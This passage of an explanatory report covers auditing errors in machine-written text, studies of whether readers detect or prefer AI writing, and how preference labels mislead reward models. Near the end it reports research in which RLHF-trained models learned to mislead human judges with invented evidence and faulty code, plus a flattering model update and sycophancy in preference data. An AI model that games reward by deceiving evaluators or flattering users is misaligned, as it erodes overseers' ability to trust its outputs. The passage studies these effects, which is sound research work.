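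In each of three further rounds, a software agent searched the literature and gave a verdict with evidence, and the students decided whether that evidence was better than what they already had. Their score rose to 90.9 per cent. They did not simply defer to the agent. In one breakdown, they switched from a wrong answer to the agent's correct one on 22.4 per cent of the claims, and a wrong agent misled them on 2.8 per cent. The extra rounds also gave them more time with each claim, so the agents may not account for all of the improvement.

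After these rounds, 27 per cent of the test claims without a planted error counted as unsupported. That isn't the error rate of a typical report, because the researchers had looked for risky claims, and "unsupported" includes claims on which the evidence was inconclusive. Still, these fluent reports contained many claims that a specialist with enough time and evidence would not accept.

### How to audit a set of texts

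A tester who wants to know how many errors a set of texts contains, and how many her raters miss, can work as follows.

1. Define the kinds of error that count, and have raters highlight the exact words, name the kind and explain the problem. The tester can then weight errors by severity, as MQM does, and reject marks that are only matters of taste.
2. Plant known errors in some of the texts, along with a few unusual but true statements to catch raters who reject everything.
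3. Give raters the source material, web access and enough time to use both. They should check that a cited source exists, that its title and authors match, and that it supports the claim. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), existing benchmarks for report-writing systems test whether sources support claims but not whether the cited web addresses exist.
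4. Have two raters mark every text independently, then check each mark to remove false alarms.

Dividing the number of real errors a rater finds by her recall on planted errors gives an estimate of the total number of real errors. The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. If they are easier to find, they inflate her recall and the estimate is too low. Huang and colleagues based their planted errors on a pilot study of mistakes that such systems had made.

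Language models can help find errors, but they miss some too. Iwamoto and colleagues altered words and numbers in newspaper articles and asked models to find the changes without looking anything up. GPT-5.4 scored 52 per cent on F1, a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged items that were errors.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

The overlap between two raters gives another estimate of the total. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then use the share of marked fish in the next catch to estimate how much of the population they marked.

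Suppose Ana and Ben independently check fifty newsletter notes like the one about the pool. Ana finds 30 errors and Ben finds 24, with 18 in common. Ana has caught 18 of Ben's 24, or 75 per cent. If she catches the same share of all errors, her 30 are 75 per cent of the total:

N = (30 × 24) / 18 = 40

Together they have found 36 different errors, so about four remain. With numbers this small, the standard error of the estimate is about 3.

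The calculation assumes that an error Ben finds is no easier for Ana to find than one he misses. In practice, some errors are easy for everybody and others are hard for everybody. If the notes also contained 20 invented surveys and neither rater opened any references, Ana would still find 30 errors and Ben 24, with 18 in common. The formula would still give 40, but the real number would be 60.

The estimate also falls short when the blind spot is only partial. Suppose there are 60 errors, and each rater has a 90 per cent chance of finding any of the 30 easy ones and a 10 per cent chance of finding any of the 30 hard ones. Each should find about 30, with about 24.6 in common, which gives an estimate of 37. In general,

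estimate ≈ N × ab / (ab + c)

where *a* and *b* are the raters' average chances of finding an error, and *c* is the covariance of those chances, which is positive if the errors that are hard for Ana tend to be hard for Ben. A positive *c* makes the estimate too low. If Ana checks only figures and Ben checks only sources, *c* is negative and the estimate is too high.

Raters can agree closely and still miss the same errors. In their pilot, Huang and colleagues found that a second rater from a slightly different specialism often deferred to the first or made the same superficial judgement, which raised agreement without making the answers more accurate.

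Planted errors can expose the problem. Suppose the tester plants 30, and a third of them are invented sources, the same proportion as among the natural errors. Ana finds 15 of the other 20 and none of the invented sources, so her recall is 50 per cent, and the 30 natural errors she found imply a total of 60. The gap between 60 and 40 gives the tester reason to look for a kind of error that both raters miss. With 30 planted errors, the 95 per cent interval for Ana's recall implies a total between about 45 and 90. With 200 planted errors and the same recall, the range would be about 53 to 70.

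False alarms instead inflate the capture-recapture estimate, because raters seldom make the same one. If six of the twelve errors that only Ana marked turn out to be correct text, the estimate drops from 40 to 32. Professionals often disagree about errors. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared professional annotators who had marked the same translations and found an F1 agreement of only 0.51, counting any overlap between two spans as a match. At that level, Ana and Ben would share about 14 errors instead of 18, and the estimate would rise to 51. Without checking the marks, a tester can't tell whether the extra errors are real.

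### What a second pass finds

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested how much a second review adds. Professional translators marked errors in news translations, then reviewed a marked copy and could delete, change or add marks. The marks were either their own or another translator's, and they weren't told which.

| Change, as a share of the original marks | Chinese–English | English–German |
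|---|---|---|
| Added to their own marks | 30.1% | 41.0% |
| Deleted from their own marks | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Added to another translator's marks | 59.2% | 54.6% |
| Deleted from another translator's marks | 25.3% | 20.9% |

If we treat the revised list as correct, the first pass had found about 75 per cent of the Chinese–English errors and 69 per cent of the English–German ones when translators reviewed their own work. When somebody else reviewed it, those figures fell to 56 and 59 per cent. Some of the added marks may be matters of taste, but many were probably real errors, because agreement between separate groups of translators rose after the second pass.

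Reviewers can also trust existing marks too much. Riley and colleagues added false marks to correct words, and the translators kept 12.8 per cent of them for Chinese–English and 24.8 per cent for English–German. One translator kept 78.8 per cent. A second pass over somebody else's marks therefore cannot replace independent rating, and its results should not be used in the capture-recapture formula, because a reviewer who can see the errors the first rater marked will mark most of the same ones. Ana and Ben should each finish alone before they exchange their work.

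The tester should audit human texts in the same way, with the same raters and the same kinds of planted error. The workers in Dou and colleagues' study also marked errors in professional journalism, and some of those marks were probably mistaken. Forty errors in fifty machine-written notes would count against the model if fifty notes by real parents contained ten errors, but not if they contained forty-five.

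## Studies that measured both detection and preference

In most studies, readers judge either who wrote a text or how good it is. A few studies have measured both detection and preference on the same kind of text, and their results show which of the four combinations occur. The results differ on whether readers prefer human writing. Much of the difference comes from who the readers were, which human writers were compared with the machine, and whether readers knew or guessed which text was which.

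### Recognised and preferred, or mistaken and preferred

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had people judge the same ten pairs of passages twice. Each pair explained why an action, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint to pay for drugs, was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was among the best answers from 68 students in an introductory philosophy course.

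In the first round, 286 American adults compared the passages on ten questions, such as which writer was more virtuous and which passage they agreed with more. Nobody had told them that a computer wrote any of the passages. The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. Participants had rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every question, but GPT-4 failed the authorship test because they identified its passages significantly more often than chance.

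Aharoni and colleagues had expected people to do no better than chance at identifying the computer. They suggest that people may have recognized GPT-4's answers because they were better than expected from a person. Length could also have helped people identify them, since GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' averaged 324. GPT-4 was compared with students who wrote a few sentences each, so its win doesn't show that it would beat moral philosophers.

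Poems gave a different combination of results on detection and preference. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, compared poems by ten well-known poets with imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. Because that is an older model, the results are now mainly of historical interest. Readers with no special knowledge of poetry made 16,340 judgements about authorship and were right 46.6 per cent of the time. They judged the imitations to be human more often than the real poets' work. According to a Nature Asia press release, the five poems least often judged to be human were all by real poets.

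Another 696 people rated the poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Those who weren't told who wrote the poems gave the machine's higher ratings. The imitations both passed as human and scored better, at least with these readers. The computer scientist Ernest Davis disagreed with them about the quality in a reply titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024).

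The word "indistinguishable" in the title of the poetry study is too strong. With that many judgements, an accuracy of 46.6 per cent is significantly below half, so readers had noticed a difference between the poems but mislabelled them. Porter and Machery suggest that readers found the machine's poems easier to understand and expected to like human poems better, so they concluded that a person had written the poems they enjoyed.

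### How a known or guessed author changes a rating

The researchers randomly assigned the people who rated the poems to three groups. They told one group that a person had written the poems, told another that an AI had, and told the third nothing. The group told "AI" gave lower ratings than the group told "human" on 13 qualities, whether a person or an AI had actually written the poems.

Horton, White and Iyengar (2023), in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, found the same effect with pictures. They showed 119 people 28 images and randomly labelled half of each person's images "AI-made" and half "human-made". The "AI-made" label lowered the average rating by 0.18 points, about half a standard deviation. The drop was largest in ratings of how expensive the picture looked (0.45 points) and how skilful it was (0.30). Because the labels were random, the images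 under each label were equally good on average, so the gap must have come from the label.

Random labels can also separate this bias from a real difference in quality. Suppose a tester labels human and machine recipes at random, and raters score them from 1 to 5:

| | Labelled "human" | Labelled "machine" |
|---|---|---|
| **Human recipes** | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| **Machine recipes** | 4.3 | 3.8 |

The "machine" label lowers a recipe's rating by half a point whether a person or the machine wrote it, and the machine's recipes rate 0.3 points higher than people's under either label. If every label had been true, the tester would have compared 4.0 for people's recipes with 3.8 for the machine's and wrongly concluded that people write better recipes.

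Hiding the labels removes the bias only if raters can't guess the source. Let *b* be the bonus that a rater gives to a text she believes a person wrote. Let *h* be the share of human texts that she takes for human, and *m* the share of machine texts that she takes for human. Her guesses then change the human texts' average lead by

b × (h − m)

If *b* is half a point and she is right about 90 per cent of the texts from each source, *h* is 0.9, *m* is 0.1 and the human texts gain 0.4 points, compared with 0.5 if the tester had printed the true labels. If she can't tell the sources apart, they gain nothing. The readers of the poems judged machine poems to be human more often than they did human-written poems, so *h* − *m* was negative and any such bonus would have favoured the machine poems.

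A tester can't measure *b* by checking whether raters prefer the texts they guess to be human. If Porter and Machery are right, readers like a poem first and then decide that a person wrote it, which would produce the same pattern without any bias. Random labels avoid this problem because the tester assigns them before anyone reads the texts. They work less well if an obviously machine-written text gets a "human" label that nobody believes, so the tester should ask raters at the end whether they believed the labels.

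The order of questions matters for the same reason. Aharoni and colleagues asked about quality before they mentioned computers, so few participants had a reason to rate a passage lower because of its author. Before the reveal, they also asked what sort of person participants thought had written the passages, so anyone who already suspected a computer could write that in.

### Nineteen researchers and nine languages

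In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) wanted to find the upper limit of people's ability to detect machine text. The human texts came from 16 datasets in nine languages and included news, Wikipedia articles, tweets, student essays and peer reviews. Eleven models produced the machine versions. The 19 judges were all researchers or students in language technology, and each judged texts in a native language. In most tests, they saw a human text and a machine text side by side and picked the human one.

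The judges averaged 87.6 per cent accuracy over almost 9,000 examples. This fits the earlier finding by Russell and colleagues that people who work with machine text are good at recognising it. Accuracy reached 100 per cent on Russian news but was close to 50 per cent on Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and Arabic tweets. In 16 of the 21 sets of results, the figure comes from a single judge, so it may reflect that person's ability as much as the language.

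The judges then listed the features that had helped them identify the machine texts. Human texts had more specific names, numbers and places, more cultural detail, and more variety in length and structure. Machine texts followed a formula, often with bullet points. The judges wrote new prompts to correct these faults, and the same models generated new texts. Accuracy fell on all 13 datasets that the judges retested, to an average of 72.5 per cent. Some of the new prompts included instructions to add specific details and references, which make a text look more human even if the details are false.

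Finally, ten annotators said which texts they preferred in six of the datasets:

| Texts | Detection accuracy | What annotators preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese answers from Zhihu, a question-and-answer site | 98–100% | Mostly human |
| Chinese student essays | 97–98% | Mostly human |
| Russian news | 100% for one annotator, lower for two | Human for the first, machine for the other two |
| Arabic news and encyclopedia summaries | 82% | Machine in at least two thirds of cases |
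| Russian academic summaries | 80% | Machine in at least two thirds of cases |
| Arabic tweets | 50% | Machine in at least two thirds of cases |

Overall, participants preferred the human text in about half of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that people are biased towards human writing when they recognise it and tend to prefer machine text when they don't.

These results are hard to interpret because annotators chose among one human text and two machine texts, one from the original prompt and one from the improved prompt. They could also reject all three. An annotator picking one of the three at random would choose a machine text two thirds of the time, so "at least two thirds" shows a preference for machine text only where the share is well above that.

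When readers choose among one human text and two machine texts, the human text would win a third of the time by chance, so winning half the time is a good result. If the two machine texts are equally good and we extend the Bradley-Terry rule to three options, the human text would beat either one in two out of three head-to-head comparisons. The overall result of "about half" therefore leans towards human writing and is not a tie.

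The datasets may also differ in quality. The annotators complained that machine-written essays jumped between ideas, repeated the title and used grand phrases that said little. These faults show that a machine wrote the essay, and they are also good reasons to prefer the human one. A model has fewer chances to make them in a summary, which is short and takes its facts from the source. Machine summaries could therefore be both harder to detect and better than machine essays, in which case unbiased annotators would produce the same table.

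Of the three annotators who read Russian news, the one who recognised every human article preferred human writing, and the two with medium accuracy preferred the machine's. Differences between datasets can't explain this, because all three read the same kind of news. Bias might explain it, but so might attentiveness, since a more attentive reader may both recognise machine text and notice what is wrong with it. Three annotators are also a very small sample.

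Another result counts against a strong bias towards human answers. Wang and colleagues collected answers to 100 emotional questions from Zhihu, on subjects such as divorce and depression. Three of the four annotators preferred the machine's answers, though Zhihu answers were among the easiest to identify. The human answers were sometimes mean-spirited, and any such bias was too weak to make up for that.

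Making texts look more human with the improved prompts did not reliably make people like them more, either. Annotators liked the improved version of the Russian summaries best, but they preferred the original version of the Arabic ones. To test for bias, the researchers would have to put random labels on the same texts and measure how much the annotators' choices changed.

### Fiction before and after fine-tuning

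*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a much larger experiment comparing machine fiction with work by trained writers. The researchers paid 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, $75 per passage to write up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Margaret Atwood and Kazuo Ishiguro. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions, with 20 sample excerpts and a description of the author's style. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

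The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then saw a human and a machine passage side by side. They chose the better-written one without being told where either came from. In a separate task they also saw the original author's passage, and chose the closer imitation. The results for writing quality were:

| Machine text | Readers | Odds ratio | Share of choices that went to the machine |
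|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | Trained writers | 0.13 | about 27% |
| Prompted only | General readers | 1.82 | about 57% |
| Fine-tuned | Trained writers | 1.87 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned | General readers | 5.42 | 70% |

An odds ratio above 1 means readers chose the machine's passage more often, but these ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. Chakrabarty and colleagues divided the odds that a reader chose the machine's passage by the odds that she chose the human one. With only two passages, the second figure is the reciprocal of the first, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. A ratio of 5.42 therefore means ordinary odds of about 2.33 to 1, or 70 per cent, which matches the share they published. The two figures for prompted text in the last column come from the same calculation.

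Both groups read the same pairs, so the difference between them must come from the readers. Trained writers clearly preferred human work to prompted machine text, while general readers slightly preferred the machine's. The trained writers also agreed with one another far more. After the machine was fine-tuned, their kappa for quality was 0.67, so two of them picked the same passage in about 84 per cent of pairs. Although their overall split was fairly close, at 58 to 42, they had clear and shared opinions about particular pairs. The general readers' kappa was 0.12, with about 63 per cent agreement.

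The human passages in this experiment were commissioned imitations of famous authors, not the authors' own work. Each fine-tuned model produced one passage, which the researchers paired with three human ones, so the 90 fine-tuned pairs contain only 30 different machine texts. Still, readers chose the machine's passage for quality more than half the time for 28 of the 30 authors, so a few unusually good machine passages can't explain the result.

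The researchers used two software detectors. Pangram, a commercial one, flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. GPTZero flagged 91 per cent of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. Trained writers chose prompted passages less often when the passages had higher Pangram scores, and the researchers estimate that clichés account for about a sixth of that link. General readers didn't mark those passages down. Clichés can therefore make machine writing easier to detect and put off trained readers without bothering general ones.

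### When a preference becomes "indistinguishable"

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) describes the same experiment, with the same 28 writers, the same authors and 131 general readers, so it shouldn't count as a second study in favour of the result. Its figures look different because they take the majority vote of several judges on each pair, which usually widens a lead. Counted this way, the trained writers prefer human work in 82.7 per cent of prompted pairs and machine work in 62.2 per cent of fine-tuned pairs.

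Chakrabarty and Dhillon infer from these votes that fine-tuning makes machine writing "indistinguishable even to trained writers", because the gap between trained and general readers' preferences shrank from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7. But the judges only chose which passage was better written or closer to the author's style, and were not asked to identify who wrote it. The narrower gap shows that the two groups' preferences became more similar, but not whether either group could identify the machine's passage.

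In this experiment, the votes count against the claim that the machine's passages pass as human. In 81 per cent of the fine-tuned pairs, most of the trained writers thought the machine's passage was the closer imitation. A judge who saw the original author's passage, consulted three trained writers, and knew that they usually chose the machine's passage could label the majority's choice "machine" and be right about 81 per cent of the time.

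The two claims were easy to merge because the detectors stopped flagging the text and the writers started to prefer it. In interviews afterwards, several writers were shocked, and one said she had thought she was better at recognising AI writing. But she had discovered that she liked a machine's passage without having tried to identify it. The participants in the study by Aharoni and colleagues liked the machine's passages and could also identify them.

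Chakrabarty and colleagues cite an article in *The New Yorker* in which accomplished novelists struggled to tell fine-tuned imitations from human writing. That makes it plausible that many readers would fail to tell them apart, but it isn't a measured detection rate. A proper test would give new readers labelled practice examples, then show them the same 90 pairs and ask which passage in each pair came from the machine.

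### Better readers or better opponents

Trained readers often judge machine writing more harshly than lay readers do, just as professional translators were harsher than crowd workers. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to explain this using five existing datasets of short stories and film synopses, which 101 people had rated. For each reader, they trained a small program to predict preferences from 17 features of a text, such as sentence length, vocabulary and changes of mood. The readers fell into two groups. Most lay readers cared about readable prose with rich language, while most experts gave more weight to how themes developed and how rhythm and emotions varied.

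The share of comparisons in which readers preferred the machine's text varied enormously:

| Human writers | Machine writers | Readers | Preferred the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average writers | A small model, BART | Business students | 57.59% |
| Writing students | 12 language models | Literature students | 22.95% |
| The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | Critics | 13.12% |
| Authors in *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 | Critics and writers | 2.16% |

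Marco and colleagues argue that much of this variation reflects real differences in what readers value. The table can't establish that, because the studies with more expert readers also used better human writers, and the models and kinds of story differed too. Business students might also prefer a story from *The New Yorker* to one by GPT-4, and critics might see little difference in quality between BART and an average writer. The fiction experiment is stronger evidence that preference depends on the reader, because trained writers and general readers judged identical pairs and disagreed.

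Readers may also have had different information about the source. Marco and colleagues describe all five datasets as blind, but also write that the synopsis study with business students varied what readers learned about the author. If some of those readers saw labels, that study's figure of 57.59 per cent may include some of the label bias described earlier.

### Do people want a machine to sound human?

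The studies so far compared human writing with machine writing. When people choose between two machine answers, they seem to slightly prefer the one that sounds less human. In *HUMT DUMT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) measured tone with a score called HumT, which compares how probable GPT-2 makes a text after "he said" or "she said" with how probable it makes the same text after "it said". A friendly "Hello!" scores high, and computer code scores low.

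In all five preference datasets studied, the preferred answers had a lower average HumT than the rejected ones. The differences were small. The largest was about 4 per cent, in PRISM, which has participants from 75 countries. Preferred greetings sounded slightly more human than rejected ones, but this difference was not statistically significant.

People may have liked those answers because they had less filler, rather than because they sounded less human. The rejected answers often opened with phrases such as "happy to help", which add words but no information. To test the effect of tone, Cheng and colleagues trained a model to sound less human and had people compare its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. Raters preferred the new model's answers on 40 per cent of prompts and the original's on 36 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Some found the new answers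 clearer and more informative, and some disliked a machine claiming to feel sorry. Others preferred the original because it was friendlier.

HumT doesn't measure whether a text would pass as human in an authorship test. Readers may be sure that a person wrote an encyclopedia article even though its tone is impersonal. But the result means that developers can't assume people will prefer an answer because it sounds more like a person.

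### The four combinations in practice

These studies provide examples for three of the four combinations, though sometimes software was the judge of authorship:

| | At quality parity | Not at quality parity |
|---|---|---|
| **The judge can sort the sources** | Prompted fiction: software flagged 97%, and general readers found it as close to the author's style as human work (Chakrabarty and colleagues) | Moral explanations: readers beat chance and rated GPT-4 higher (Aharoni and colleagues). Prompted fiction: software flagged 97%, and trained writers preferred human work (Chakrabarty and colleagues). Chinese essays: researchers sorted 97–98% correctly and mostly preferred human work (Wang and colleagues) |
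| **The judge cannot sort the sources** | No firm example. Arabic tweets come closest (Wang and colleagues) | Poems: readers were right 46.6% of the time, and other readers rated the machine higher (Porter and Machery). Fine-tuned fiction: software flagged 3%, and both groups of readers preferred the machine (Chakrabarty and colleagues) |

The example of parity in the top row passes an equivalence test, but only for style. When general readers judged which prompted passage was closer to the author's style, the odds ratio was 1.06, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.90 to 1.25. This corresponds to a machine win rate of 51 per cent, with an interval from about 49 to 53 per cent, well inside an equivalence range of 45 to 55 per cent. The same readers preferred the machine's passages for quality.

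The Arabic tweets are a weak example because so few people judged them. One person tried to identify the authors and got half right, and two people gave preferences. If those two chose a machine tweet about two thirds of the time, that would match random picks among the three tweets, but two people's choices can't show that the tweets were equally good.

In both examples where the judge failed to identify the machine's text and quality differed, the machine's text was better. None of these studies includes a machine's text that passed as human but was worse. The GPT-3 studies by Clark and colleagues and by Dou and colleagues come closest, but the two studies used different passages. Poems and fiction are also poor places to look for hidden errors, because they contain few facts for a reader to check.

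## Which failure damages preference data

Preference data can still be good when raters fail to recognise a machine's writing, but it gets worse when they can't tell which of two answers is better. A label records which answer a rater chose, not who she thought wrote it. A rater who believes a person wrote two recipes can still pick the one with the right amount of rice, and training treats her choice the same as that of a rater who recognised the machine's writing.

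A rater who can't rank the two recipes still has to click on one. The effect of her click on the reward model depends on why she couldn't rank them.

### Three reasons for a near-even split

Near-even splits are common in this work. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online participants compared pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public collection of Anthropic's preference data, and picked the same answer as the existing label 56.1 per cent of the time. The collection's own researchers and annotators had agreed only 63 per cent of the time.

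Raters may split because the two answers are equally good. Each label is then random, and as labels accumulate, each answer is preferred about half the time. The reward model correctly gives the two answers nearly equal scores, so the main harm is the money wasted on the labels.

Raters may also split because one answer is better but the difference is hard to see. If 55 per cent of raters pick the better answer, a single label is very weak evidence, but a majority of 101 raters will be right 84 per cent of the time. Developers rarely buy that many labels for one pair, and they don't have to, because a reward model pools labels from thousands of pairs. If raters slightly favour correct quantities across those pairs, the model can learn the pattern from one label per pair.

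The dangerous case is a hidden difference, where one answer is better but a surface cue leads most raters to prefer the other. Collecting more labels then makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

Random slips can't turn a faint difference into a hidden one. If raters pick the better answer with probability P, and chance reverses a share *e* of their labels, the better answer's share becomes

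e + (1 − 2e) × P

The share of labels favouring the better answer stays above a half as long as P is above a half and *e* is below a half. If P is 0.88 and random errors reverse 30 per cent of the labels, 65 per cent still favour the better answer. The gap between the fitted scores shrinks from 2 to about 0.63, but the better answer still scores higher.

Wu found the same pattern in reward models trained on hh-rlhf with some labels randomly reversed. Reversing 10 per cent of the labels lowered accuracy, the share of pairs ranked correctly, by only 0.9 percentage points. The gap between scores shrank much faster, halving when about 16 per cent of the labels were wrong for the smaller of two models and about 33 per cent for the larger.

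Wu then reversed the 30 per cent of labels with the smallest score gap, which changed the smaller model's preference on 40 per cent of pairs. Reversing the 30 per cent with the largest gap changed it on 23 per cent. Mistakes that cluster on hard pairs therefore do more harm than the same number of mistakes on easy ones. However, Wu treated the original labels as correct, so the experiment measures departure from those labels, not from true quality.

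### A polished mistake against a plain correct answer

Suppose someone asks how much rice to use in a pudding for ten. Answer A correctly says 300 g in one plain sentence. Answer B wrongly says 250 g in a neatly formatted recipe with a friendly introduction. On the scale of the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater noticing the error adds 2 units to A's score, and the polish adds 0.5 to B's.

A rater who notices the error sees A ahead by 1.5 and picks it 82 per cent of the time. A rater who misses it sees B ahead by 0.5 and picks A only 38 per cent of the time. If 10 per cent of raters notice, A's share of the labels is

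0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.38 = 0.42

Buying more labels for this pair has the opposite effect to buying them for a faint difference:

| Raters per pair | Majority picks the better answer, faint difference (55%) | Majority picks the better answer, hidden difference (42%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 42% |
| 11 | 63% | 30% |
| 101 | 84% | 6% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | Almost never |

With 101 raters, the majority picks the wrong recipe about 94 per cent of the time.

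If a share *r* of raters notices the error (the error recall), A gets 0.38 + 0.44*r* of the labels, so it wins more than half only if *r* is above about 28 per cent. A more serious error lowers that threshold only a little. Even if every rater who noticed the error chose A, recall would still have to reach about 20 per cent, because the other raters would still favour B. A stronger surface cue raises the threshold a lot. If polish were worth 1 unit instead of 0.5, recall would have to pass 50 per cent.

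Measured recall falls on both sides of these thresholds. Dou and colleagues' trained workers seem to have caught fewer than 20 per cent of arithmetic mistakes and self-contradictions, while Huang and colleagues' specialists caught more than half of the planted errors on their first pass. Neither group was choosing between two answers, and a rater who sees a different number in the second answer may check. Still, the figures make it plausible that ordinary raters would miss a difference between answers when it comes from ordinary mistakes.

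### What the reward model learns

When 42 per cent of the labels favour A, B's best-fitting score is higher than A's by ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. More labels only make that estimate more precise.

A reward model also has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it learns how much each feature of an answer adds to its score. Suppose the data include pairs that differ in only one respect. When both answers are correct and one is polished, raters pick the polished one 62 per cent of the time, and the model learns that polish adds 0.5. When both are equally polished and one is wrong, the 10 per cent of raters who notice the error pick the correct answer 88 per cent of the time, and the rest choose at random. The correct answer then gets 54 per cent of the labels, and the model learns that correctness adds only 0.15.

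Raters who see both features give correctness four times as much weight as polish, but the reward model has learned to give polish more than three times as much weight as correctness. Even the 0.15 for correctness applies only if the model can detect the error, because otherwise it can't reward correctness at all.

Whether this harms the language model depends on how polish and correctness are correlated in its answers. Suppose half its answers are polished, and that 40 per cent of the polished answers and 60 per cent of the plain ones are correct, so half of all answers are correct. If a reward model that scores only polish picks the best of eight answers, it will nearly always pick a polished one, and accuracy will fall to about 40 per cent. Accuracy would stay at 50 per cent if polish were unrelated to correctness, and would rise if polished answers were more often correct.

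A developer who watches only the reward model's scores won't notice the problem. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had reward models pick the best from samples of increasing size. The model trained on pure noise, made by reversing half the labels, gave its picks steadily higher scores as the samples grew. A reward model trained on the original labels did not score those picks any higher. The scores of models trained on noise also tracked answer length more closely than the scores of models trained on the original labels, so labels from true ties may do some harm when they make up most of the data.

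### Preference scores and confident prose

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested how much factual errors lower a text's overall score. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, most of them from language models. One group of crowd workers checked each text for ten kinds of error, and a different group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

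The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most. Factual errors and misreporting the source material also lowered it, but by much less.

The raters may have given facts little weight because they missed the errors, or because they saw them and did not mind much. The estimate also relies on crowd workers to identify which texts contained errors. If these workers missed many, some texts counted as correct were wrong, and the estimate would understate the effect of an error.

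A second experiment showed that crowd workers miss errors, and that tone affects how many. The researchers secretly told the models to answer some prompts with authority and others with caution. They annotated 300 examples for each kind of error themselves and compared their marks with the workers'. The workers marked fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. By the researchers' count, cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, but the workers thought they contained more. The researchers knew what they were looking for, so their marks are not a neutral standard, but a hidden difference would produce a reversal like this.

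Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. As Hosking and colleagues point out, better answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't prove that raters reward confidence. The researchers also found fewer factual errors in answers with more complex language, so raters had some reason to treat complexity as a sign of accuracy.

Agreement with the user can also act as a surface cue. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis of hh-rlhf in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

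### Training that makes mistakes harder to catch

If raters reward persuasive mistakes, training might make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models that are now long out of date. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

One model answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it in two separate runs, one with a reward model built from ratings of such arguments and one with a general reward model built from public votes on chatbot answers. The other model wrote programs for problems from APPS, a coding benchmark, and the researchers rewarded it if a program passed the two simplest tests.

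The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The readers had the passage and three minutes for each answer. The students had ten minutes and could run the code. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from before or after the training.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | Judgements that were wrong, before | After |
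|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| APPS | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the first row, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points, and for programs it rose by 18.3. The models barely became more accurate. In the first set-up, people ended up doing worse than chance, so their judgements now favoured wrong answers. They hadn't put in less effort, since readers used the full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. Trained models invented more convincing evidence, and some of their faulty programs passed every test the students wrote.

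In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the experiment had a serious flaw. They found in its code that the reward models for the reading task never saw the passage, so they could judge only how an argument sounded. During training, the language model saw only a short extract, and GPT-4o estimated that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model learned to choose the same option, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

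They then retrained with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and reward and accuracy no longer conflicted. When they went back to the short extracts, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text. The coding task had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the prompts cut short.

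Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with people. The original study's first author told them that the reward model wasn't given the passage because the human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. Some rating jobs do work this way, but the original paper presents its set-up as standard practice and doesn't mention the missing passages.

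The study is therefore good evidence for the narrower claim that training favours arguments that sound right when the reward model can't detect errors. Its reward model had no access to the passage, which made it like a rater with an error recall of zero. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues trained against the correct answers instead, and the resulting models misled people far less. It is still unknown how often the feedback in ordinary training is this poor at catching errors. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in real products, but they say the feedback in those cases came from users rather than hired raters.

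### When authorship does matter

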